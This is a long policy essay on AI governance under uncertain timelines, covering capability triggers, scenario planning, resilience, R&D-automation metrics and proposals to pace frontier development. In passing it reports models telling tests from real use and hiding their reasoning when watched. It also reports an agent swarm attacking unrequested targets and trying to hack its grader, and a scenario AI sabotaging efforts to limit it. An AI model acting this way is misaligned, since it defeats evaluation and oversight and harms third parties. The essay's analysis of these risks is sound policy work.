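The two rules differ more than the table suggests. If the government varies the probability of an explosion and keeps the other two futures in the same proportion, the full regulator has the highest expected value below about 31 per cent, and licensing has the highest above about 37 per cent. The testing office comes first only in the narrow range between, so a government that trusted its probabilities would rarely choose it.

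The testing office is still a sensible compromise between people who disagree. If one group puts the chance of an explosion at 20 per cent and another at 50, the first wants the regulator, while the second wants licensing and thinks the regulator would do slightly more harm than good. The testing office is worth 11.5 units on the first group's figures and about 9 on the second's, so both could accept it.

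The robust rule still requires some judgment of probability, because someone has to decide which futures are plausible enough to list. If the government leaves out the explosion, the full regulator qualifies and beats the testing office in both remaining futures. If it adds a future in which a later government abuses the emergency powers, perhaps no policy qualifies. The minimum acceptable result matters too, since licensing would also qualify if ministers could tolerate a loss of 20. Officials who use this rule should therefore publish their list of futures and their minimum so that critics can dispute them.

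### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an evidence dilemma, in which AI improves quickly but evidence about its risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench rules that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Strict licensing in a plateau and late regulation in an explosion are extreme versions of these two mistakes.

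The latest edition, from February 2026, considers three paths plausible up to 2030. Progress could slow or level off, for instance because data or energy run short. It could continue at recent rates, or it could accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. The report recommends no particular policy. METR has since estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. This makes dramatic acceleration more likely than it looked in February, though progress could still be steady after a single doubling.

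Waiting may not produce the evidence either, and tests may even become less conclusive each year. The same report warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss dangerous abilities before release. This is a good reason to start early with measures that produce evidence, such as reporting duties and independent testing, but a weaker reason to do so with detailed technical rules.

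A law can also be too early in one respect and too late in another. *The closing window for AI governance*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, points out that the European Union took over three years to pass its AI Act and will find it difficult to amend. The think tank fears that the EU acted too soon and may have committed its institutions to an approach that doesn't fit how AI develops. But it also criticises the Act for leaving out defence, job disruption and the concentration of power.

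### RAND's advice

Sarma and colleagues recommend using AGI forecasts the way defence planners use contingencies. Planners prepare for a war over Taiwan or another attack like that of 11 September 2001 without first agreeing how likely either is. An event warrants a plan if it is plausible, would have serious consequences and would take a lot of preparation. On this view, an agency should have a plan for AGI arriving within a few years even if most of its staff doubt that it will.

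The RAND researchers then compare the consequences of preparing too little and too much. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments aren't ready, companies could deploy dangerous systems without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050, a government that prepared in the 2020s will have paid early for testing facilities and technical staff that it could use anyway. Preparing too little therefore looks like the worse mistake.

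But the harms of too much preparation are easy to overlook, partly because nobody can count the inventions that researchers gave up on. Compliance costs favour large companies over start-ups, and badly designed rules could hold back AI that defends computer networks. The RAND team also warns that people can justify almost any spending by arguing that preparing too little is worse than preparing too much. In the table above, for example, someone could make strict licensing look best, however unlikely an explosion is, by claiming a large enough benefit in the explosion column.

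To avoid this, Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much they depend on timing. They would start now on the measures worth having on any timeline: technical expertise in government, the capacity to test AI systems, tracking of capabilities, and forums for international coordination. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if AI arrives early, and waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if it arrives late. Governments that adopt policies that depend on timing should say which timeline they are assuming and plan to reconsider.

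The researchers also match policies to different kinds of evidence. They advise basing security rules on what AI has been shown to do and assuming the shorter of the plausible timelines. Help for workers can wait until there are measurable effects on employment and wages, but governments must build the means to deliver it beforehand, since retraining schemes and portable benefits take years to legislate and set up.

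RAND recommends continuing to support American AI research, computing infrastructure and talent on any timeline. This is the least convincing part of the scheme. If the main danger is a race that leads to an intelligence explosion, more computing infrastructure could bring that danger closer. The policy is robust only if American leadership is beneficial in every future, which is disputed. RAND also largely assumes that investment and progress will continue and does not work through a long stagnation, so its "robust" policies haven't been tested against the full range of futures.

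Language models wrote most of the first draft of RAND's text. The researchers gave outlines to GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, then revised the results and checked every reference. They found invented citations, outdated facts and overconfident claims. They saw no sign that the errors pushed the analysis in one direction, but acknowledged that the models might share blind spots. The study recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Its use of these models is in tension with that recommendation, because three such organisations made them. However, the study's advice is conventional enough that readers can judge it on its merits.

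### Scenarios without probabilities

To test a policy against several futures, a planner first needs descriptions of them. Public bodies and think tanks have published three sets of scenarios since mid-2025. *The future of AI* (Centre for Future Generations, July 2025) has five scenarios with two endings each. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has four. The Government Office for Science published five in June 2026, replacing its 2023 set.

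| | Centre for Future Generations | Hobbs and colleagues | Government Office for Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies most | Pace of progress, and whether one actor dominates | Pace of progress | Pace of progress, then security, jobs, access and cooperation |
| Slowest future | AI settles into useful but narrow applications | AI stays at about its level of late 2025 | Progress slows, but AI still becomes substantially better than in 2026 |
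| Fastest future | AI automates its own research and becomes superintelligent | AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks by 2030 | AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029 |

The Centre for Future Generations started with 25 factors and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI agents could make AI research as a whole at least three times as fast. These questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The team discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten stories, and revised the stories using comments from 20 outside experts.

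Some of the discarded futures were quite plausible. The team left out worlds in which anyone can download powerful models and no large-scale misuse follows, because it thought misuse was more relevant to policy. That is a reasonable way to choose test cases, but it means that how often misuse appears in the scenarios doesn't show how likely it is. The nine questions also leave out a very sudden takeoff, from AI doing half of AI research to superintelligence in under a month. The team reasoned that the main effect would be to make AI more likely to pursue the wrong goals. For anyone planning an institution, a takeoff that short also rules out nearly every response that needs a new law.

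The British method is similar. In 2023 officials picked five major uncertainties and two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. They removed the incoherent ones, and experts chose five of the remaining 13 by vote. The 2026 version has six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5. It leaves out any new action by the British government so that a department can add its own policy to each scenario and work out what would change.

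A full regulator that opens in 2032 would make no difference in any of the five stories, because they are all set in 2030. Any protection people have by then must come from temporary measures. The government can learn this from the test without agreeing on a single probability.

The scenarios also show why pace alone is a poor guide to danger. In two of the British stories AI progress slows by the same amount, but defenders mostly keep up with AI-assisted attackers in one and generally fall behind in the other, where freely downloadable models become almost as good as the best private ones. The Centre's plateau scenario has two endings, both of which follow a leading company's last enormous training run. In the first, the run disappoints, investors leave and AI becomes an ordinary tool. In the second, the run works, a rival soon releases a comparable model for anyone to download, and hackers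 remove its safeguards. Ransomware then cripples shops, logistics networks and local governments. A policy that assumed slow progress was safe would fail in the second ending.

Parts of these sets are already out of date. Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025. In their second-slowest scenario, AI in 2030 can do well-defined tasks that take people hours or days. GPT-6 Astra has already reached that level on METR's tasks. In their next scenario, AI in 2030 can do many professional tasks that take people a month, and METR's trend reaches that length in 2027. METR's tasks are tidier than most professional work, so the slower scenarios could still prove accurate for ordinary office work, but for technical work, 2030 now looks likely to resemble the two faster scenarios.

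The fastest British scenario may also be too slow for a stress test. In it, AI begins to overtake experts in 2029, while Lifland and colleagues think a superhuman AI researcher, a somewhat easier milestone, will probably arrive in 2027. A department that passed all five tests might still be unprepared for what some forecasters consider the most likely future. A version of this scenario that begins two years earlier would be simple to add.

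None of the three exercises assigns probabilities to its scenarios. The nine experts interviewed for the OECD mostly expected progress to slow or continue, but they thought a much wider range was possible and had little confidence in their predictions. Scenarios can help find weaknesses in a policy without probabilities, but a finance ministry dividing a budget between preparing for a plateau and preparing for an explosion in AI progress needs at least rough weights. If nobody provides them, the ministry may treat every scenario as equally likely.

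### When one story takes over

A detailed scenario can also make one future seem more certain than its writers intended. *AI 2027* describes an intelligence explosion in 2027. In comments on an AI Futures Project post, a reader accused Kokotajlo of telling everyone that only a year or two remained. Kokotajlo replied that the group had always published a range of dates, with his own median in 2028 and Lifland's in 2030 or 2032. The reader answered that many other people had taken 2027 as a confident prediction. One exchange is weak evidence, but it is plausible that many readers misunderstood, since the year is in the title.

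Adding detail to a scenario makes it more convincing but less likely. If a scenario contains ten independent developments, each with an 80 per cent chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is about 11 per cent. A reader who finds every step believable may easily conclude that the whole sequence is probable.

Detail is still useful for testing a plan, because the planner must say who does what and when. The AI Futures Project challenges people who have policy proposals to test them this way. One of its checks is whether a plan depends on a major government acting against its own incentives. A commenter adds that scenario writers often assume someone has the authority to order and enforce a pause, which may be the hardest part of the plan.

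Publishing several scenarios makes readers less likely to fix on one, but they may then settle on the most comfortable. RAND warns against planning mainly for futures that are comfortable and seem probable, and argues that preparing for harder ones often yields tools that also work in easier ones. A department could guard against both habits by asking which scenario would make its policy fail before discussing which is likely.

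### Resilience, and the time it takes to build

Narayanan and Kapoor think the best policy under this much uncertainty is resilience, the capacity of institutions and systems to limit harm and recover from it. In *AI as Normal Technology* they argue that resilience would help even if they are wrong that AI will spread slowly, as earlier technologies did. They prefer it to restricting who can build powerful AI because they think restrictions would be hard to enforce and would concentrate AI in a few hands, so that a single failure could do enormous damage.

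Much of the recommended resilience work would be worthwhile even if AI progress plateaued. Better computer security, for example, would help hospitals, which already face ransomware. The Centre for Future Generations gives similar advice for cybersecurity, the economy, public information and government institutions. Sarma and colleagues, citing Narayanan and Kapoor, add that a new AI ability becomes a serious threat only if attackers can get past real-world obstacles. Resilience adds to those obstacles without requiring governments to predict which model will be dangerous.

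A policy that is right for both slow and fast AI development may still take too long to carry out if development is fast. Suppose a hospital network replaces a quarter of its vulnerable software each year. If AI that can exploit the old software becomes widely available after four years, the network will be ready. If that happens after one year, three-quarters of the software will still be exposed, and an attacker may need only one way in.

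Defenders can use AI too, but even if it doubled the pace of replacement, half of the software would still be exposed after a year. Defenders also need models as good as the attackers'. In the British takeoff scenario, the United States controls the best systems and gives close allies limited access several months later, and public release follows several months after that. A hospital outside the United States would be defending itself with older models at a time when a few months made an enormous difference.

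Labour policy has the same weakness. Sarma and colleagues accept that if AI automated much office work at once, retraining might fail because comparable new jobs might not appear in time. In the abrupt-change scenario for Britain, only half of the displaced workers find new jobs. Unemployment insurance would still help in that scenario if the government could pay for it, but a retraining programme designed for gradual change might have few jobs to train people for.

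Resilience also protects people better against attacks and accidents than against an AI that has escaped human control. Backups let a hospital recover from ransomware, but they are much less useful if the leading AI already runs critical systems and secretly sabotages attempts to limit it, as in the British takeoff scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such a future unlikely, so this limitation matters less to them than to Christiano. A government that thinks it has even a few per cent chance of happening would need a way to prevent such a system from being built or deployed, as well as ways to recover from smaller failures.

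Because time may be short, Sarma and colleagues advise starting with quick preparations. Within months, a hospital can make offline backups and practise working without its computers. These measures would help if AI progress plateaued and would still be in place if it sped up abruptly next year, whereas the software replacement needs several years without disruption.

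## Rules that respond to the pace of progress or limit it

A government that wants protection against explosive AI progress without imposing strict licensing during a plateau could pass a licensing law now that takes effect only if AI reaches a stated level. Such a rule, called a trigger, needs an indicator to watch, a threshold, an action that follows, and someone to check whether AI has reached the threshold. Until it does, companies remain free to set their own pace. Since the summer of 2026, some of their leaders have argued for limits on that pace.

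### Testing real triggers

Sarma and colleagues, in their RAND study, give two examples of possible thresholds: AI automating over 50 per cent of AI research, and AI completing multi-week software projects autonomously. An agency that adopts either one still has to decide what to do when AI reaches it and who checks whether it has. The agency also has to choose how to measure the indicator, which can matter more than the number. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 50 per cent for the share of Google's new code that AI generates. Anthropic's August figure for lightly supervised research work is 26 per cent. An official who counted code might think AI had reached the first threshold, while one who counted lightly supervised work would think it some way off. When AI reaches the second threshold depends on the success rate required. On METR's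 January trend, AI reaches month-long tasks nine months later at 80 per cent success than at 50 per cent.

The threshold also has to be low enough to leave time for the action to take effect. Anthropic's share rose by about five points a month between March and August. If that rate continued and licensing took six months to introduce, a government that waited until the share was 50 per cent would not have licences in force until it reached about 80 per cent. To have licences in force at 50 per cent, the government would have to begin at about 20 per cent.

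The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to protect a model with stronger security once it reaches the "High" level for AI self-improvement. A model reaches that level when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. This threshold is easy to picture but hard to test. By September 2026, OpenAI reported that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take staff days, which sounds like the work of a good engineer, but people often had to step in. Few researchers still work as they did in 2024, so the comparison relies more on memory each year.

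OpenAI itself decides whether a model has reached the level. Its 2025 framework also lets it relax the requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards, as 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out. That is understandable for a company that fears losing customers to a careless rival, but it means the trigger constrains OpenAI least when competition is most intense.

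According to the same source, OpenAI stopped its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. But about half the time, Astra could tell that it was in a test, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers said they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it. A trigger therefore also needs a rule for inconclusive results, because if they count as passes, a model that recognises tests will pass more often.

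### Anthropic's threshold and its outside reviewer

Anthropic's 2025 scaling policy defined dramatic acceleration as two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, happening in one year. A model able to cause this would need much stronger protection against theft, and Anthropic expected that it would have to make a detailed case that the model was safe. Anthropic does the first check, and METR has reviewed its work.

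In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR concluded in May that Anthropic's evidence did not support this claim. It criticized the staff survey and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. METR would probably have rejected the claim on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in key fields and nobody had publicly reported that it had.

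METR's reviewers approved the report but expected Anthropic to revise it, and they wrote a second review to cover the changes. They finished about three months after the report, too late to affect the model's release. The lack of public reports will also become weaker evidence if companies keep more of their best research systems to themselves.

By November the debate was about whether Anthropic had passed the threshold, and Ajeya Cotra thought it seemed to have done so already. METR estimated that month that Anthropic's overall pace of progress had about doubled, but that AI accounted for a factor of only about 1.7. A threshold of 2 is therefore crossed if all acceleration counts, but not quite crossed if only AI's contribution does. The 2025 wording concerns what a model can cause, which suggests that only AI's contribution counts. But METR compared Anthropic's pace with its pace before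 October 2025, and progress across the industry had already sped up in 2024, so a comparison with 2018 to 2024 would probably give a higher figure. Careful reviewers could disagree about whether the threshold had been crossed, and a company that wanted to keep going could choose the reading that suited it. A threshold needs to specify its baseline and which causes of acceleration count before any company gets close to it.

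### Fourteen ways to watch automated research

The paper by Chan, Padarath and colleagues proposes 14 metrics that could supply better indicators. Some track how much of AI research is automated, and others track the pace of progress. Several concern the oversight gap, the difference between how much human oversight the research needs and what it gets.

| Type | What companies would track | Suggested for confidential reports to governments |
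|---|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's scores on research tasks; AI compared with people and with mixed teams; how often oversight systems catch deliberate sabotage; signs of misaligned behaviour; compute needed for a given performance | |
| Surveys | Staff views on how much AI helps; AI's part in high-stakes decisions | AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
| Daily operations | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI's work; attempts by AI to subvert research | Attempts by AI to subvert research |
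| Organisation | Number of researchers and spread of their performance; how the company divides its compute; compute's share of research spending; what AI may do without approval | How the company divides its compute; compute's share of research spending |

The companies would collect most of this data, because only they have access to it. Governments would build systems for confidential reporting, possibly using industry-wide totals to protect each company's secrets. Non-profit research groups could estimate staff numbers and the division of compute from public sources, design the surveys and write the software that tracks researchers' time. Outside auditors might see figures too sensitive to publish.

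The metrics are most useful together because each can mislead on its own. Compute's share of spending rises when AI replaces staff, but also when chips become more expensive. Staff numbers could fall because of automation or a bad year. A defect rate can fall while the number of faults rises. Suppose AI makes 1,000 changes to a company's code each week and 2 per cent have faults. If a better model makes 8,000 changes a week and 1 per cent have faults, the rate halves but the number of faults rises from 20 a week to 80. If reviewers spend no more time checking than before, the oversight gap has grown even though the AI has improved. If AI is also taking part in more high-stakes decisions, the paper would treat the combination as a serious concern.

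Several metrics are easy to collect. Companies already run capability tests, and they know their own headcount and spending. Counting defects properly takes more work, because someone has to tag each piece of AI output and track what happens to it. It would be especially valuable to compare how much AI raises the output of safety teams and of the rest of the company. If AI doubled the output of capabilities researchers but raised that of safety researchers by only a fifth, a single figure for overall productivity would not show the gap.

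### The companies ask for brakes

In July 2026 staff at the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Its 1,224 signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace automated AI development. They included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi stresses that the signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so people who disagreed about the danger could still sign.

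The signatories said they wanted governments involved because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. All the companies might prefer that everyone slow down rather than race, but each does better by racing, whatever the others do. A company that holds a model back for a month may lose customers, investors and researchers to one that doesn't.

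In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further in September and called for companies to improve AI capabilities more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing far faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their work. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet through a lasting network of hijacked computers.

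Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that researchers could learn little from them about controlling dangerous ones. He now believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment (making AI pursue the goals its makers intend) could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company with an employee's access, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with rival governments. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

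OpenAI soon made the same commitment. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all supported the essay, while President Trump rejected a slowdown and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold China back. OpenAI's response somewhat supports Amodei's theory that a company can improve the whole industry by setting an example. But a delay would set a company back much more than evaluators would, so OpenAI's response is weak evidence that rivals would match a delay.

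On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, set a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and let the government block models whose safety has not kept up with their capabilities. He still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, because an authoritarian state might then build advanced AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely.

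He also announced two steps that Anthropic would take alone. It would postpone pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research to make future models more capable. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if safety work is not far enough along by January. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

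### Why six weeks of delay buys two or three days

Lifland (2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* to estimate that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

The six-week delay slows progress so little because Anthropic's research continues. Its staff and existing models keep finding better algorithms, which the postponed run can use. Anthropic loses only the extra help the new model would have given during those weeks. If the new model would have made research 6 per cent faster than the best existing one, having it 42 days later would set research back by about two and a half days. (The 6 per cent is illustrative, not an input to Lifland's model.) The delay would slow progress far more if the company also stopped its research,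 or if the new model were a much better researcher than the old one.

A waiting period works differently because it applies again to each new model. Amodei wants the law to set it at 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) simulated how much such a period would delay superintelligence.

| Measure | Milestone | Median or modelled delay | Source |
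|---|---|---|---|
| One six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superhuman AI researcher | 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI that does nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Superhuman AI researcher | 2 months | Lifland |
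| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | AI that does nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The delays grow over time because each model reaches the researchers late, which further delays its successor. They stay fairly small because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The two sets of estimates agree well, but both come from the AI Futures Project's model, so any mistake in it would affect both. Lifland's figures for the longer wait also assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which he calls generous.

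None of these measures comes close to the year or two that Amodei hoped for. If each day of waiting continued to produce about 2.1 days of delay, as in the 60-day simulation, a one-year delay would require waiting nearly six months. An extra 126 days would make little difference to a regulator that needs five years to open, but could be very useful for quicker work, such as testing a new model for sabotage before it helps to build the next one.

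Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Anthropic's offer to wait 14 days almost absurd. He compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when he ought to stop. Even on his optimistic assumption that six more generations of Claude remain before the most dangerous point, six waits of 14 days would total only 12 weeks. Lifland is less critical and sees some value in Anthropic practising a technique that it might later need to use for longer.

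Outsiders can't easily confirm that either step has happened. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. The 14-day rule exempts safety and security work, so Anthropic decides which research counts as improving capabilities. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale in October. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real, but that disclosure doesn't let outsiders check the next one.

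Embedded evaluators could provide that check if they can see training schedules and records of how staff use each model. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi reports that the companies have not given evaluators full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets. He also suspects that a company could easily game a compulsory risk report by writing one document to satisfy the law and following a different one internally.

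### Ways to write a speed limit

In their September paper on the intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues want governments to develop tools including a speed limit on capabilities growth, the option to shut down high-stakes AI research experiments, and ways to verify international agreements. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, they would not start until July 2028. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher before then, in 2027, unless companies slow down.

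The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, is less sure that a slowdown would be worth its downsides. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes first setting thresholds at which automated research is likely to pose severe risks. If AI passed one, the government would partly slow progress by giving companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads existing AI faster.

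| Limit | Proposed by | What someone has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the growth of capabilities | Chan and colleagues; draft SAFE AI Act | How fast a company's best models improve |
| Waiting period before a model helps with research | Amodei | What staff use each new model for |
| Cap on compute for AI research | Lifland | How a company uses its chips |
| Block on capable models until safety improves | Amodei | Both capability and safety |
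| Shift away from the riskiest research | Fist and colleagues | Which research is risky |

A cap on the growth of capabilities is the most direct limit, but compliance with it is probably the hardest to measure. Suppose the law allows a gain of 14 points a year on a capabilities index, and scores typically fall within three points of a company's true trend. A company that secretly doubles its pace will be only 3.5 points over the limit after three months. That is hardly more than the usual scatter, so a fine at that stage might punish a company for random variation. After a year the excess is 14 points, which is clearly more than noise, but by then the company has made as much progress as the law allows in two years. Testing internal models every month would help, provided the models perform at their full ability on the tests.

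In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers the idea of pacing to a pause. One response is to limit the inputs to progress. A cap on compute is attractive mainly because an inspector can count chips more easily than capabilities. But a fixed cap allows more research as software improves. Tadepalli estimates that the compute needed for a given task falls about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the same chips could run two and a half times as much automated research a year later, and a government would have to lower the cap regularly to hold research steady.

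Lifland prefers compute caps to Amodei's idea of blocking models that lack matching safety improvements, because nobody yet knows how to judge reliably whether a model is safe enough. He still thinks the government should be able to block a model, because otherwise each company would weigh the risks of its own products. Both approaches are defensible, but an imperfect compute cap could slow all companies, including careful ones, and case-by-case blocking would reward careful companies only if officials judged well.

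### Rivals and lost benefits

The most common objection to any American limit is that China would keep going. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. But Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. She suggests that in practice the answer is always a larger lead. If so, trying to get further ahead before slowing down could postpone a slowdown forever while speeding up AI.

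ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work closely. They learn from American models' answers, published techniques and sometimes stolen secrets. If American companies slow down, Chinese companies have less to copy and probably slow down too. The analysis concludes that limits on compute or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Holding back public releases could preserve the lead, though it wouldn't slow research inside the companies.

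Even if China didn't slow down at all, a 60- to 90-day wait would use up a modelled 3.5 to 5 months of the United States' estimated six- to seven-month lead. The United States would probably stay ahead, but only narrowly. A slowdown of a year or two would probably lose the lead unless China slowed as well. Lifland's main disagreement with Amodei is that he thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, and therefore an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate one. If China's government insisted on racing, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing.

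His plan is more consistent with his view of the risk, but it could fail in more ways. A pause would use up the lead during the talks, and China might prefer to prolong them as long as possible. Amodei's plan avoids that danger by requiring much less, but it may require too little to matter.

Delay also means more deaths from diseases that AI could help cure. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan warn against taking a slowdown lightly, because AI might bring new cures and abundant robotic labour. They still want to prepare for one, because the balance of benefits and risks could be very different if companies come close to fully automating their research. On the lost benefits, 80,000 Hours argues that people could keep using existing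 models under a limit on new ones, and that they have barely begun to make the most of them.

That reply works well for office software but less well for diseases that only a better model could help cure. A stronger reply is that a slowdown postpones most of AI's benefits, while a lasting catastrophe would end them. If the benefits came evenly over 50 years, a four-month delay would lose about 0.7 per cent of them. The delay would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of losing everything by more than 0.7 percentage points. This estimate is crude because people who die during the four months would never receive the later benefits, and a delay reduces the risk only if researchers use the time well. Still, the required reduction is small for anyone who puts the risk near Christiano's 15 per cent.

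### Forecasts that change what they predict

Beliefs about timing helped produce these proposals. The July letter began from the companies' belief that they might be close to automating AI research. After METR's November report, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts earlier and called for a pause or a substantial slowdown. thezvi notes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that collective action to limit progress would lengthen timelines again.

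The same forecast can also start a race. A government that expects superhuman AI in 2027 may conclude that it must build it first. President Trump answered Amodei that "whoever wins AI wins". On that view, slowing down makes sense only if everyone else does too. Investors may respond to an early date by buying more chips, and companies may move more staff to automated research.

A forecaster can't easily predict which effect will be larger. Suppose a milestone has a 60 per cent chance of arriving in 2027 without a serious slowdown and a 10 per cent chance with one. If a slowdown has a 10 per cent chance of happening, the overall chance of arrival is 55 per cent. Publishing the forecast can change that figure even if the forecaster's view of the technology stays the same. If the warning raises the chance of a slowdown to 50 per cent, the overall chance of arrival falls to 35 per cent. If it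 instead sets off a race that raises the chance of arrival without a slowdown to 75 per cent, the overall chance rises to about 69 per cent.

If people heed a warning and slow development, the warning will look false. Suppose a forecaster gave a milestone a 60 per cent chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown and a 10 per cent chance with a serious one, while a sceptic gave it 5 per cent either way. If there is no slowdown and 2027 ends without the milestone, the sceptic had given that result a 95 per cent chance and the forecaster only 40, so an observer who had trusted them equally should now trust the sceptic about 2.4 times as much. If there was a serious slowdown, the forecaster had given the same result a 90 per cent chance, so the observer has learned almost nothing about whom to trust. Many people will trust the forecaster less anyway, and fewer will listen to the next warning.

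If a government starts licensing in response to a trigger, and the licensing works and no catastrophe follows, companies will say that the licences were unnecessary. Officials will have little evidence to offer in reply. They could prepare by recording, before they act, what they expect to see if the danger is real. For instance, they might expect existing models to keep making research faster even while the company trains no new ones. Evaluators inside the company could check this during the slowdown, and if research didn't speed up, officials would have a reason to lift the limit early.

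thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He thinks that a plan which assumes more time than that is a bad plan, and so is one that fails if the crucial events come later. A speed limit can meet both demands if it has an expiry date and the government can renew it. Companies would know that a false alarm wouldn't bind them forever, and officials wouldn't need a new law each time the forecast moved.
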